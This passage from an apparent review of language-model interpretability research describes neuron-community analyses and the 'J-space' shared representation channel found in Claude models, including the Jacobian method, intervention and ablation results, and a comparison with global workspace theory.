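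The same run also compares co-firing with joint influence directly, which is rare. When Shilov and colleagues picked each passage's neurons by the strength of their activity, without the gradient, the resulting communities covered only 2.7% of passages and did no better than the shuffled groups. This result comes from one model and one kind of test, but it is a serious reason for caution about maps that rely on activity alone, such as the lobes of Li and colleagues and the modules of Yu and colleagues.

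The remaining 90% of passages may still involve organised groups, because the method examines only the last token of each passage and misses any group whose members work at different positions. Like Yu and colleagues' method, it also places each neuron in at most one group at each setting. Shilov and colleagues found that the results depend on the choice of text and settings, and they studied only one model.

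### The J-space: a shared channel

Specialised groups would need some way to pass results to one another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate for this in Anthropic's Claude models, the J-space, which is a small set of representations that many different computations use.

They began by looking for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change to this vector will change the final layer's vector at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these changes to a first approximation, and the method averages it:

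J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of text. In a single passage, the Jacobian partly reflects how that passage happens to use the information. Averaging keeps the effects that hold across contexts. Multiplying J(ℓ) by the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

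In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, these directions carry meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and readings from later layers show little more than the next token. Within this range, around 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

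They have a much larger influence than this figure suggests. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to arrive at "spider" before it can answer "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. To check whether the J-space was responsible, the researchers split other representations of the intermediate concept into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Replacing the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and replacing the outside part changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space.

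One representation can also serve several computations. Exchanging the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the method worked in only 76 of 192 trials. The network's weights are consistent with this role, since in the middle layers an MLP amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

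Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then suppressed the J-space by removing its ten strongest directions at every token, sparing words that the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model also became much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets. It did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

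A model can need the same information both inside and outside the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. They found this pattern in nearly every trial with eight passages. They call the tasks that survive "automatic", but they can't reliably predict which tasks will survive, so the label partly restates the result.

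The method is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to a single token, and it cannot show how several concepts fit together. The researchers don't know what causes information to enter the J-space, or whether the early layers lack such a channel or the method fails to detect it. Most importantly for the search for organs, they provide no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules with specific functions, and a shared channel could exist with or without such modules.

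The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain share information through a common channel. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory as an account of consciousness. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they welcome the parallel but point out differences in architecture. Loops between brain regions can sustain activity, while a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The model's depth and the further tokens it produces may partly make up for the lack of such loops.

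They also note that the theory predicts dedicated neurons in the brain, with long connections to distant regions. The J-space has no such population. Its directions involve ordinary units that also carry other information, so a method that sorts neurons into separate groups would probably miss it, however important it is to the model.
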